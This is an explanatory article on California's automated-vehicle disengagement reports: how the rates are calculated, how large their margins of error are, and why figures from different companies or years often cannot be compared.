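# Disengagement reports and driver reaction times as measures of automated-vehicle safety

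## What a disengagement is and why it is used to judge safety

An automated vehicle has a driving system that can do all the driving within set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. Companies developing these vehicles test them on public roads, usually with a trained employee or contractor, called the test driver, in the driver's seat. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode is switched off because the technology failed or because safety required a person to take control. From 2014 until April 2026, every company testing in California had to report its disengagements each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports.

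People outside the companies soon read these counts as a measure of how well the cars drove. Fortune (2016) noted that Google's test cars had never caused an accident, then wrote that the company's disengagement report gave "a clearer picture of how dependable Google's software is". IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* added up the 2016 reports of nine companies and called every disengagement in them a failure. The companies used the counts in much the same way when the numbers were good. Waymo (2017), which grew out of Google's project, offered its California report as one indication of its progress.

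### One takeover, from alert to manual control

Suppose a test car is driving itself along a city street when one of its sensors starts to return bad readings. The software detects the fault and alerts the test driver, who takes the wheel or brakes. The car is then in what California's rules call conventional mode, with a person in active physical control. This is an automatic disengagement because the driving system started it. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), an early analysis of the California reports, lists typical causes, including detection failures, communication breakdowns, map or calibration errors, and hardware faults.

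In a manual disengagement, the test driver takes over without an alert. For example, the driver may see a cyclist drifting into the lane and doubt that the car will respond. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers also took over in bad weather, near construction work, to change lanes in heavy traffic, or because they felt uncomfortable with what the car was doing.

An automatic disengagement can happen only if the system detects a problem. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, it won't alert the driver, who has to catch the mistake. If the driver misses it too and nobody gets hurt, the failure may never be reported, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a study of how to argue that an autonomous system is safe. They add that the number of automatic or driver-initiated disengagements can change while the driving system stays the same. Engineers can change the threshold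 at which the software disengages, and drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less.

In the first round of reports, which ran to November 2015, only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated automatic from manual disengagements. Researchers using later reports often added a category for planned disengagements, which are part of a scheduled test of the technology. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), a review and analysis of the California records, cites a study by Boggs and colleagues in which people initiated 25% of the sampled disengagements.

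### What California made companies report

California's testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history note in the California Code of Regulations' *Purpose* section. The legal definition of a disengagement stood first in section 227.46 and, after a renumbering, in section 227.50, which the California Code of Regulations titles *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It covers a deactivation of the automated mode in either of two situations:

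- a failure of the technology is detected;
- the safe operation of the vehicle requires the test driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle".

For vehicles with no driver on board, a later amendment added deactivations that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires.

Under this wording, switching the system off at the end of a shift is not a disengagement, because nothing failed and safety did not require it. But when the California DMV explained in 2026 why it was dropping the requirement, it described the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The text of section 227.50 doesn't support so broad a reading. If the regulator could describe its own rule that way, companies may well have interpreted it differently from one another too. Because the rule used the word "requires", they also had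 to judge whether each manual takeover was needed for safety.

The rules also fixed the contents of the annual report. In the version in force in September 2024, a company had to give:

- the miles that each vehicle drove in automated mode on public roads, month by month;
- the kind of place where each disengagement happened (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility);
- the facts that caused it, such as weather, road surface, traffic or construction, in language that a non-technical person could follow;
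- who or what initiated it: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger;
- whether the vehicle was capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time.

The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and the report was due on 1 January. A company's first report instead covered the period from the date of the permit to 30 November of the following year, which could be eleven to twenty-three months, so its raw total can't be compared directly with the next report's.

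The required fields changed over time. The original rules, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints in full, required reports to state whether each disengagement was part of a planned test and how much time passed between the alert and the driver's taking control. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) proposed adding fields for who initiated the disengagement and what type of incident the takeover had prevented. Of these four fields, only the one for who initiated the disengagement is in the 2024 text. Later reports therefore show who ended the automated driving and roughly why, but they were not required to state what would otherwise have happened.

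The reports also gave the type of road for each disengagement but broke down miles only by vehicle and month, so readers couldn't use them to calculate a company's rate of disengagements per freeway mile. Bloomfield and colleagues name this as one of the main limits of the data, since driving mostly on controlled-access highways probably produces fewer disengagements than driving on crowded city streets.

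The reports left out a good deal of driving. They excluded testing outside the state, testing on private roads, simulation, and any system below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels. A Level 3 system drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt a person to take over, a Level 4 system needs no person within its conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could. Systems below Level 3 are driver-assistance features that need someone's constant attention.

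The largest exclusion was driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer its vehicles to the public and charge for rides. Companies did not have to report disengagements for this driving, so once they moved cars from testing to paid service, the reports no longer included those cars' miles or failures. The 9 million miles in the last published set, for December 2024 to November 2025, are test miles only. In its announcement, the DMV also warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

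### Why a proxy is wanted

The harm people care about is crashes, especially those that injure or kill, but counting crashes directly is slow. According to testimony from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, a road test like the one for a driving licence could show basic driving skills but could not assess safety. The remaining option is to drive a great many miles and see what happens.

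In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They started with the safety record of human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Write F for the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of getting through that mile without one is R = 1 − F. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now suppose a fleet has driven n miles with no deaths, and its owner wants to claim with confidence C that its fatality rate is no worse than F. The claim holds up if a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a small chance, 1 − C, of so clean a run:

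Rⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, 1 − C is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is about −3.00. If F is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891 and its natural logarithm is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives about 275 million miles. As a check, human driving at the 2013 rate would result in three deaths on average over that distance, and when the average is three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

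A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. And 275 million is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and ran all three for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

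| Miles a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that its rate is no worse than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what its rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that its rate is 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

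These figures depend on the benchmark. The human rate covers every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, whose fatality rate is about twenty times the average. Excluding motorcycles lowers the human rate and so increases the miles needed. The rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994. Injury and crash figures have a separate problem because many injuries and crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that 60% of crashes are missing from the data.

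A more basic objection is that the calculation starts from no knowledge of the fleet, when engineers usually have other evidence about a system before it reaches the road. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a statistical method that combines prior confidence from such evidence with the miles driven. If the prior confidence is fairly high, the amount of testing needed could become feasible. But they also point out that miles count as evidence only for the version of the software that drove them, and companies update their software often.

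Even so, the gap in 2016 was very large. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode in six years and been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Disengagements were much more frequent. IEEE Spectrum counted 124 for Waymo in 635,868 miles in 2016. At the human rates in the table, the same distance would produce about one reported crash and 0.007 deaths. A year of driving thus gives almost no information about the death rate but produces enough disengagements to show a trend.

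A proxy is useful because it is frequent and easy to count, while the event it stands in for is rare. The RAND report *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) calls such proxies leading measures, and calls crashes, injuries and deaths lagging measures. Besides disengagements, it considers traffic violations and "roadmanship", the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create. Proxies are most needed early in testing and become less necessary as miles accumulate, since there are enough crashes to count long before there are enough deaths.

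### Four tests of a proxy

Being frequent is not enough. Test drivers also adjust their seats often, and nobody would estimate crash risk from that. For a disengagement count to say something about safety, it has to pass four tests:

1. **Everyone counts it the same way.** Two companies that see the same event, or one company that sees it in two different years, should record the same thing.
2. **It is linked to the harm.** There has to be some mechanism by which more disengagements go with more danger. A takeover from a car about to run a red light has an obvious link to crashes, while a takeover because the ride felt jerky has a weak one at best.
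3. **It predicts the harm in new data.** A pattern in one set of reports may be chance, or may reflect something else such as the number of miles driven. It should hold for years and companies that played no part in finding it.
4. **It is hard to manipulate.** A company should not be able to improve its figure without improving its cars.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues began their project when Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND for help. Their interviews produced a long list of criteria, which they also narrowed to four. A measure should be valid, reliable, feasible and non-manipulatable. They define "reliable" as objective, well defined and stable, which is close to counting the same way everywhere. "Non-manipulatable" is the same as the fourth test. "Feasible" means that someone can collect the data at reasonable cost. The four tests leave this out because California already required the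 reports.

The important difference is over "valid", which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define as the extent to which the evidence correlates with safety. That definition doesn't distinguish being linked to the harm from predicting it. A measure may have a sensible connection to crashes and still be too noisy to predict them, or it may track crashes for a few years only because both rise with mileage. They do add the useful condition that the link should not depend on circumstances. A proxy that works at high speed and fails at low speed would mislead anyone who applied it to a mixture of the two.

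They also tentatively rated disengagements low on validity, medium on reliability, high on feasibility and low on resistance to manipulation. The example they rated was disengagements per scenario on a closed course, compared with the same model before an upgrade. Reliability is probably worse on public roads, where no two companies meet the same situations. Their reasons for the ratings apply there too. A falling count may show that the system is learning without showing that it is safe. The count also depends on how a company trains its drivers and how much risk those drivers tolerate, and a driver who knows that the number matters has a reason to hold off on taking over. They still saw some value in disengagements, provided that companies defined them well and measured them reliably, because in 2018 the only other public evidence on safety was case studies of severe crashes.

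## Calculating a disengagement rate and its margin of error

A disengagement rate is the number of disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles, which are miles driven with the automated mode on. For 2016, BMW reported one disengagement in 638 autonomous miles, or 1.57 per 1,000 miles, according to *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018), a study of the first two rounds of California reports. News stories usually give the inverse, miles per disengagement, which for BMW is 638.

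The disengagement count and the mileage both need checking before the rate is calculated. Two people can take slightly different counts from the same report. For Waymo in 2016, Banerjee and colleagues give 123 disengagements and IEEE Spectrum gives 124, a difference that barely changes the rate over 635,868 miles.

A rate of takeovers by test drivers should include only miles driven with a test driver in the car. In the 2024 reporting year, companies drove 4,498,066 test miles in California, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), but 552,895 of those miles had no test driver. Dividing by the full total instead of the other 3,945,171 miles would make the rate look 12% lower than it was.

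Dixit and colleagues note that Tesla's first report claimed no disengagements and gave no other data. Nobody can calculate a rate from that report because it omits the miles driven, and zero disengagements in ten miles is a very different result from zero in 100,000.

### How far chance can move a rate

BMW's single disengagement could easily have been none, or three, with the same car and the same software. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson model, which assumes that disengagements happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate per mile. If a fleet should have μ disengagements on average over some distance, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

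P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of μ that fit reasonably well with the observed count. Its lower end is the μ at which a count of k or more would have only a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is the μ at which a count of k or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. For BMW, with k = 1, the two conditions are:

- lower end: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.0253
- upper end: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

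Dividing 638 miles by each of these gives about 25,000 and 115 miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure for the same year was about 5,170. BMW's result is therefore compatible with a car that went almost five times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, or only a forty-fifth as far. Banerjee and colleagues left BMW out of their statistical analysis for this reason, along with Ford, Honda and Uber.

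For any other count k, the limits can be calculated in Excel. The lower end is CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k)/2 and the upper end is CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k+2)/2. When k is above about fifty, k ± 1.96√k is close enough.

A count of zero has no lower end to calculate, but it still gives an upper bound. With three events expected on average, the chance of seeing none is about 5%, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so the upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by the miles. Had BMW's one disengagement not happened, the bound would have been 3/638, or 4.7 per 1,000 miles, which means at least 213 miles per disengagement. (This puts the whole 5% on one side. A two-sided interval would use 3.7 instead of 3.)

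*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target than Kalra and Paddock's, 7.1 failures per billion miles with a safety factor of two. It estimates that showing that vehicles meet it would take about 844 million miles without a failure.

The 2025 reports provide examples with larger counts. The 2025 figures and Nuro's 2024 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's press release *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, which cites DMV data. The intervals are Poisson intervals calculated from the counts.

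| Company and reporting year | Disengagements | Autonomous miles | Rate per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval for miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2016 | 1 | 638 | 1.57 | 638 | 115 to 25,000 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 103 | 210,544 | 0.49 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 244 | 157,561 | 1.55 | 646 | 570 to 735 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 174 | 3,346,709 | 0.052 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
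| Zoox, 2025 | 20 | 1,213,646 | 0.016 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |

The width of the interval relative to the rate depends on the number of disengagements, not on the miles driven. Zoox drove almost eight times as far as Nuro in 2025, but its rate is much less certain because it is based on only 20 disengagements. Disengagements were chosen as a proxy because they are frequent, but they become rarer as cars improve, so the rate becomes less certain for the same number of miles.

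Consumer Watchdog's headline also reflects the common mistake of treating an average as a maximum. Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement, but they could still go 700 miles without one. If the Poisson model holds, the chance of that is e^(−700/646), or about one in three.

### Comparing two rates

Nuro's rate went from 0.49 per 1,000 miles in 2024 to 1.55 in 2025. Dividing the second by the first gives a rate ratio of 3.2. To put a margin of error on a ratio, work with its logarithm, whose standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each count:

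√(1/103 + 1/244) = 0.1175

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.230, and e^0.230 is 1.26. Dividing the ratio by 1.26 gives the lower end of the 95% interval, about 2.5, and multiplying the ratio by 1.26 gives the upper end, about 4.0. If nothing had changed between the years, the ratio would be 1. Since 1 is far outside the interval, chance doesn't explain the increase.

These figures come from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that published them while attacking Nuro's partner Uber over a ballot measure on legal liability. The group calculated the rates correctly from its inputs, but anyone basing an argument on this comparison should add up the disengagements and miles in the DMV's own files for both years.

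The calculation also doesn't identify the cause of the increase. The software may have got worse, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the rate also reflects the test conditions. Nuro may have changed its vehicles, moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. Consumer Watchdog judged the technology by the increase, but the counts alone can't support that judgment.

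The same formula shows that many published rankings mean little. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first for the 2020 reporting year, with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520.34. At the mileage the two companies drove, this 5% gap is too small for their order or the decimals to be meaningful. To exclude a ratio of 1 from the interval, each company would have needed roughly 3,200 disengagements, which at those rates would take more than 90 million miles. All the companies testing in California together drove about a tenth of that in the 2025 reporting year.

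### Pooled and averaged rates

For the first round of reports, Dixit and colleagues give average rates of about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. The totals in Banerjee and colleagues' table give considerably lower rates of 0.80 per 1,000 miles for Google (341 disengagements in 424,332 miles) and 589 for Mercedes-Benz (1,024 in 1,739 miles).

Averaging monthly rates can produce a gap like this. A company might have 10 disengagements in 1,000 miles in its first month and 9 in 9,000 miles in its second. Its monthly rates would be 10 and 1 per 1,000 miles, which average 5.5. But its pooled rate, based on 19 disengagements in 10,000 miles, would be only 1.9 per 1,000 miles. The average is higher because it gives both months equal weight, even though the company drove nine times as many miles in the second.

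Dixit and colleagues probably did something like this, though they don't state how they averaged. Their data were monthly, and both their figures are higher than the pooled ones, as they would be if the rate was high in months with little driving. Google's rate changed a lot within the period. Automotive Fleet reports that one type of disengagement went from one every 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later.

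Banerjee and colleagues have a similar discrepancy. They report an average of 262 miles per disengagement, "aggregating per car and per manufacturer", but their totals of 1,116,605 miles and 5,328 disengagements give an average of 210.

The pooled rate is the better default because it gives every mile the same weight and the Poisson interval above applies to it directly. But it hides change within the period. By the end of the first round, Google's rate had fallen to about 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles, according to Dixit and colleagues, less than a quarter of its pooled rate. When the rate changes that fast, a separate pooled rate for each quarter is better than a single rate for the whole period.

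Choosing a period after looking at the results can also make a rate misleading. In 2017 Waymo had one disengagement every 5,596 miles, but The Robot Report also picked out its best month, November, which had one disengagement in 30,516.7 miles, about a fifth of the year's average rate. At that average rate, a month with as many miles as November would have one disengagement or none about 3% of the time. The chance that at least one of twelve such months would look this good is more than one in four, even if the cars hadn't changed.

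### When disengagements come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that disengagements occur independently and at a constant rate, and both assumptions are doubtful here. One bad sensor can cause repeated disengagements in one car, a confusing junction on a regular test route can cause them in every car that passes, and a faulty software release can raise the whole fleet's rate until engineers fix it. If twenty disengagements come from one cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

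When disengagements cluster, monthly counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measured this variation for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted a trend to each company's monthly counts, allowing for the miles driven. For each month, they squared the difference between the actual and expected counts and divided it by the expected count. They then divided the sum by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, called the dispersion, should be about 1 if the Poisson model holds. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

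A simple correction is to multiply the standard error by the square root of the dispersion. This changes the conclusion for Waymo, whose rate fell by an estimated 2.1% a month. There appeared to be weak evidence of a decline before the correction, but the corrected 95% interval for the change over the two years runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of almost 30%. Pan and colleagues conclude that "the honest action is to keep monitoring rather than to report progress". After the correction, there was still evidence of a decline for Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (about 14% a month), while Zoox's rate was flat.

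Nuro's increase would also remain statistically significant after allowing for clustering. If Nuro's counts were as clustered as Pony AI's, the interval for the rate ratio would widen from 2.5–4.0 to about 2.1–4.7. The dispersion would have to reach about 25 before the interval included 1.

The correction widens the interval but doesn't model the clusters. Recurrent-event models go further by keeping each vehicle's history instead of pooling the data. The main example is *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), usually cited in its 2022 journal version (Min, Hong, King and Meeker). It covers the same two years and four companies, with 479 disengagements among 482 vehicles. The analysis needs exact dates, which companies reported only from December 2017 onward. The cleaned files are now public in a repository described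 in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), so anyone can rerun the analysis.

In their model, the expected number of disengagements for vehicle i on day t is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's rate per 1,000 miles on that day. Companies reported miles only by month, so Hong and colleagues spread each month's miles evenly over its days. Unlike the rate in the simple Poisson model, λ₀ can vary over time. They fitted λ₀ with three standard curves from software reliability and with a flexible curve that can take almost any shape.

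They dealt with differences between vehicles in two ways. To test for them, they multiplied each vehicle's rate by its own random factor, averaging 1 across the fleet, and checked whether the factors had to vary to fit the data. They did not have to vary for any of the four companies. To get margins of error, they refitted the model thousands of times, giving each vehicle a new random weight each time. If a result depends on a few vehicles, it changes a lot as their weights change, so its margin of error is wide.

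Pony AI's fitted curve falls about a hundredfold, from 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to near 0.1. Every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove about 10 miles a day, so the interval around the early rate is very wide, and the estimated size of the improvement depends heavily on those two vehicles. Pony AI probably did improve, since its decline remains after Pan and colleagues' correction.

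Hong and colleagues found almost no difference between vehicles, while Pan and colleagues found a good deal of clustering in some of the same data. The two tests detect different patterns. A random factor for each vehicle detects cars that are consistently worse than the rest of the fleet, but not a month when the whole fleet does worse, which a faulty software release or a move to harder routes would cause. Pan and colleagues mention changes in fleet and routes as possible explanations for the extra variation. Neither group could test these explanations, because the public data don't include speed, vehicle model or software version.

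### Do rates fall as miles accumulate?

Companies test partly to find and fix faults, so the disengagement rate should fall as they drive more. Banerjee and colleagues found what looks like strong evidence that it does. They pooled the data for all the companies and compared disengagements per mile with cumulative miles driven, both on logarithmic scales. The correlation was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfectly straight downward line. They took this as a sign that manufacturers were continuously improving their systems.

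The difficulty is that miles appear on both axes. The rate is disengagements divided by miles, and on a logarithmic scale division becomes subtraction:

log(disengagements / miles) = log(disengagements) − log(miles)

Even if the number of disengagements were unrelated to the distance driven, log(disengagements per mile) would fall as miles rose, because it equals log(disengagements) minus log(miles). The more the miles vary compared with the counts, the closer the correlation between log(disengagements per mile) and log(miles) gets to −1.

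The reports come close to this. Banerjee and colleagues' table has fourteen annual totals for the eight companies they analysed. The distances range from 285 to 635,868 miles, but the disengagement counts range only from 29 to 1,442. On logarithmic scales, the counts are almost unrelated to the miles, with a correlation of −0.14, while the correlation between the rates and the miles is −0.93, stronger than the published figure.

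Waymo's cars went much farther between reported disengagements than Mercedes-Benz's. But a correlation between total miles driven and miles per disengagement mostly compares companies that drove a lot with companies that drove little, and the two groups may have differed from the start. It can't show that driving more miles made any particular company's cars better.

Following each company from one report to the next is a better test, but the results are more mixed. Six companies in the table have usable figures for both rounds. Disengagements per 1,000 miles fell from 0.80 to 0.19 at Waymo, from 71 to 7 at Nissan, from 473 to 15 at Cruise, and from 589 to 499 at Mercedes-Benz. But they rose from 24 to 54 at Delphi and from 668 to 1,467 at Bosch. Under the simple Poisson model, both increases are far too large to be due to chance. Bosch described all its disengagements as planned tests, so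 its figure may reflect its testing schedule more than how well its cars drove.

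## Checking whether two disengagement figures can be compared

A margin of error accounts only for chance. Two companies' disengagement rates can also differ because they counted different events, drove on different roads or gave their test drivers different instructions. Banerjee and colleagues found that the typical rate per car varied almost a hundredfold between companies, and they judged Waymo's cars to be about 100 times better than the competition. Before accepting a claim like that, a reader should check for these differences, as well as what changed between reports and who gains from a low number.

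The regulator, the California DMV, warned in 2019 that the reports were "not intended to compare one company with another", and it repeated the warning in its February 2026 announcement.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper from September 2026, treats disengagement reports as one example of a wider mistake, ranking systems using data that a regulator collected for monitoring. It describes four ways this goes wrong. The recorded event may not represent the ability people want to compare, the systems may have had unequal opportunities to fail, they may have worked in different conditions, and the company being judged may decide what gets recorded. The paper has no new data on vehicles. It proposes that anyone making a comparison first state their assumptions on each of these points.

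### What the company counted

Each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety, and Apple changed its definition partway through a report. In a letter to the DMV described by AppleInsider, Apple called its reporting up to June 2018 "over-inclusive". From July it disclosed only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's cars went 1.1 miles per disengagement counting every disengagement and 2,005 miles counting only important ones, so the choice of definition changed the figure about 1,800-fold.

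Apple may have narrowed its definition in good faith, since the rule required companies to report takeovers needed for safety and Apple's first count was probably much broader than that. But the rule also covered any detected failure of the technology, and the narrower count could leave out failures that led to nothing dangerous. Comparing figures can be misleading without knowing which definition each one used. Claims Journal reported that Apple's cars drove about 118 miles per disengagement in 2019, up from one mile the year before. That is about a hundred times the 1.1 miles from Apple's broader 2018 count, but only about a seventeenth of the 2,005 miles from the narrower one.

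Bosch and GM Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, both labeled all their disengagements as planned tests in the first two rounds of reports. Banerjee and colleagues concluded from the reports that the tests were planned but the disengagements occurred naturally. If so, Bosch's high rate reflected real problems and not just its testing schedule. The label doesn't show whether the disengagements themselves were planned, so neither company belongs in a ranking with companies that reported unplanned takeovers.

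Volkswagen reported 260 disengagements in about 15,000 miles, and Banerjee and colleagues classed every one as automatic. About half of Waymo's were manual. It's unlikely that Volkswagen's drivers never took over on their own judgment, so the company probably didn't count those takeovers. A fairer comparison would use only automatic disengagements, which Volkswagen had at a rate of 17.4 per 1,000 miles and Waymo, over both rounds, at about 0.22. Excluding Waymo's manual disengagements widens the gap between the two companies from 40-fold to 79-fold.

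Tesla's first report, for 2014–15, listed no disengagements, and its next listed 182 in 550 miles. Tesla again reported none for 2019, when its only automated driving on California's public roads was a 12-mile trip around its headquarters, according to Claims Journal. By the upper bound for a count of zero, that result is compatible with a car that needs a takeover every 4 miles.

Some companies also left out manual takeovers that they considered unnecessary, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a US Department of Transportation study, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Citing a Forbes column by Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, they give the example of Waymo, which simulated what would have happened without each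 takeover and disregarded the harmless cases.

Data from a small German study can show how such exclusions change a rate. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a converted Volkswagen van running open-source software for 236 km (147 miles) on a suburban route. An expert reviewed the recordings of all 30 takeovers and found that the driver had been overcautious in six, because the van was driving safely and legally. In another five, the van had stopped safely but could not plan a way to continue, and a remote operator had to step in.

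| What counts as a disengagement in the German test | Count | Rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every unplanned takeover | 30 | 205 |
| Without the six unnecessary ones | 24 | 164 |
| Also without the five in which a remote operator freed a stopped van | 19 | 130 |

The strictest of these counts is about two-thirds of the broadest. At Apple, only about one disengagement in 1,800 was "important". There is no standard way to correct for differences in definition, because the effect of changing the definition depends on what the company was originally counting.

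### Where the cars drove

In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Chris Urmson (2020) asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry area with no other traffic could be compared with 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving team before co-founding the automated-vehicle developer Aurora, had made a similar point in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018). He wrote that miles on uncongested freeways are easy to accumulate, but that developers learn less from each one than from a mile in a challenging city.

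A difference in roads can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that Company A has the lower rate on city streets and also on freeways, but does most of its testing in the city:

| Invented example | City rate per 1,000 miles | Freeway rate per 1,000 miles | Share of miles in the city | Overall rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | 0.5 | 90% | 4.55 |
| Company B | 8 | 1 | 10% | 1.70 |

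Company A's system is better on both kinds of road, yet its overall rate is almost three times as high.

Something like this could have affected the best-known comparison in the California data. In 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221. Claims Journal noted that Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View. If city streets produce more disengagements, Cruise's system may have been better on equivalent roads, but nobody outside the companies could check this.

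Seegert and colleagues' test avoids some of this uncertainty because the van drove one route with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. Disengagements occurred at speeds much lower than the van's usual speed, often near traffic lights and stationary objects. This is partly because a van that is stuck has already stopped, but the pattern still supports the view that slow, complicated streets produce more takeovers per mile than open highway.

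The solution is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of road. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) proposes doing this with maps that record where and when each intervention happened. California's reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type, and the disengagement locations alone can mislead. Khan and colleagues found that city streets accounted for about 60% of the disengagements with a stated location in 2022 and 24% in 2023. The cars may have driven less on streets, or they may have improved there. The mix of companies and the list of locations they could choose from also changed.

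### What the company told its drivers

Test drivers initiated 89% of reported disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, according to Khan and colleagues. In many of these cases the drivers were being cautious, because companies had told them to disengage if they had any doubt. (Khan and colleagues also state that people initiated 75% of the disengagements that Boggs and colleagues sampled from earlier reports. The figure of 25% in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* is probably the share that the systems initiated.)

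Most of the disengagement count depends on human judgment, and companies influence that judgment. Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and the other tells them to wait until they are sure something is wrong. The first company will report more disengagements, so a comparison of their rates would favour the second, even though its testing is riskier.

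A company can directly set part of its own disengagement count through its instructions to drivers. Urmson described "policy disengagements" at Aurora, in which drivers took over whenever the car met a situation that Aurora hadn't yet taught it to handle. For a time, drivers took over before every unprotected left turn, which is a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Aurora dropped the instruction once it decided that the system could make these turns. Dropping such an instruction lowers the disengagement rate at once. The lower rate reflects progress if the car really can make the turn, but the rate also falls if the company dropped the instruction too early, at least until drivers start to intervene for other reasons.

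Urmson contrasted these with "reactionary" disengagements, in which the driver saw a possible danger or simply disliked how the car was driving. California's reports had no field for this distinction, but they did show who initiated each disengagement, which allows a partial check. Between 2022 and 2023, disengagements by drivers fell by 25%, while those by the driving systems rose by 16%. The total fell by 20%, entirely because of the drop in driver disengagements, which are more sensitive to drivers' instructions and their trust in the system. When a company's total improves, it helps to examine the two types separately, along with the miles driven each year.

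### What changed between the years

Comparing one company's figures over time avoids some of these problems, but only if its routes, instructions and definition of a disengagement stay the same. The purpose of the testing matters too. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that driving a fully developed system to gather data is likely to produce a different rate from trying out a new component. A company could get a worse figure by testing its newest software on the road instead of a version it already trusts.

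For example, Aurora's rate fell only slightly between 2018 and 2019, from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles (Urmson, 2020, *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*). But in that time Aurora moved to three new types of vehicle and made two major hardware upgrades. In a typical mile in 2019, its cars also met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018. If those figures are right, a nearly flat rate is consistent with a much better system. They are Aurora's own figures, though, and readers can't confirm them from the public reports.

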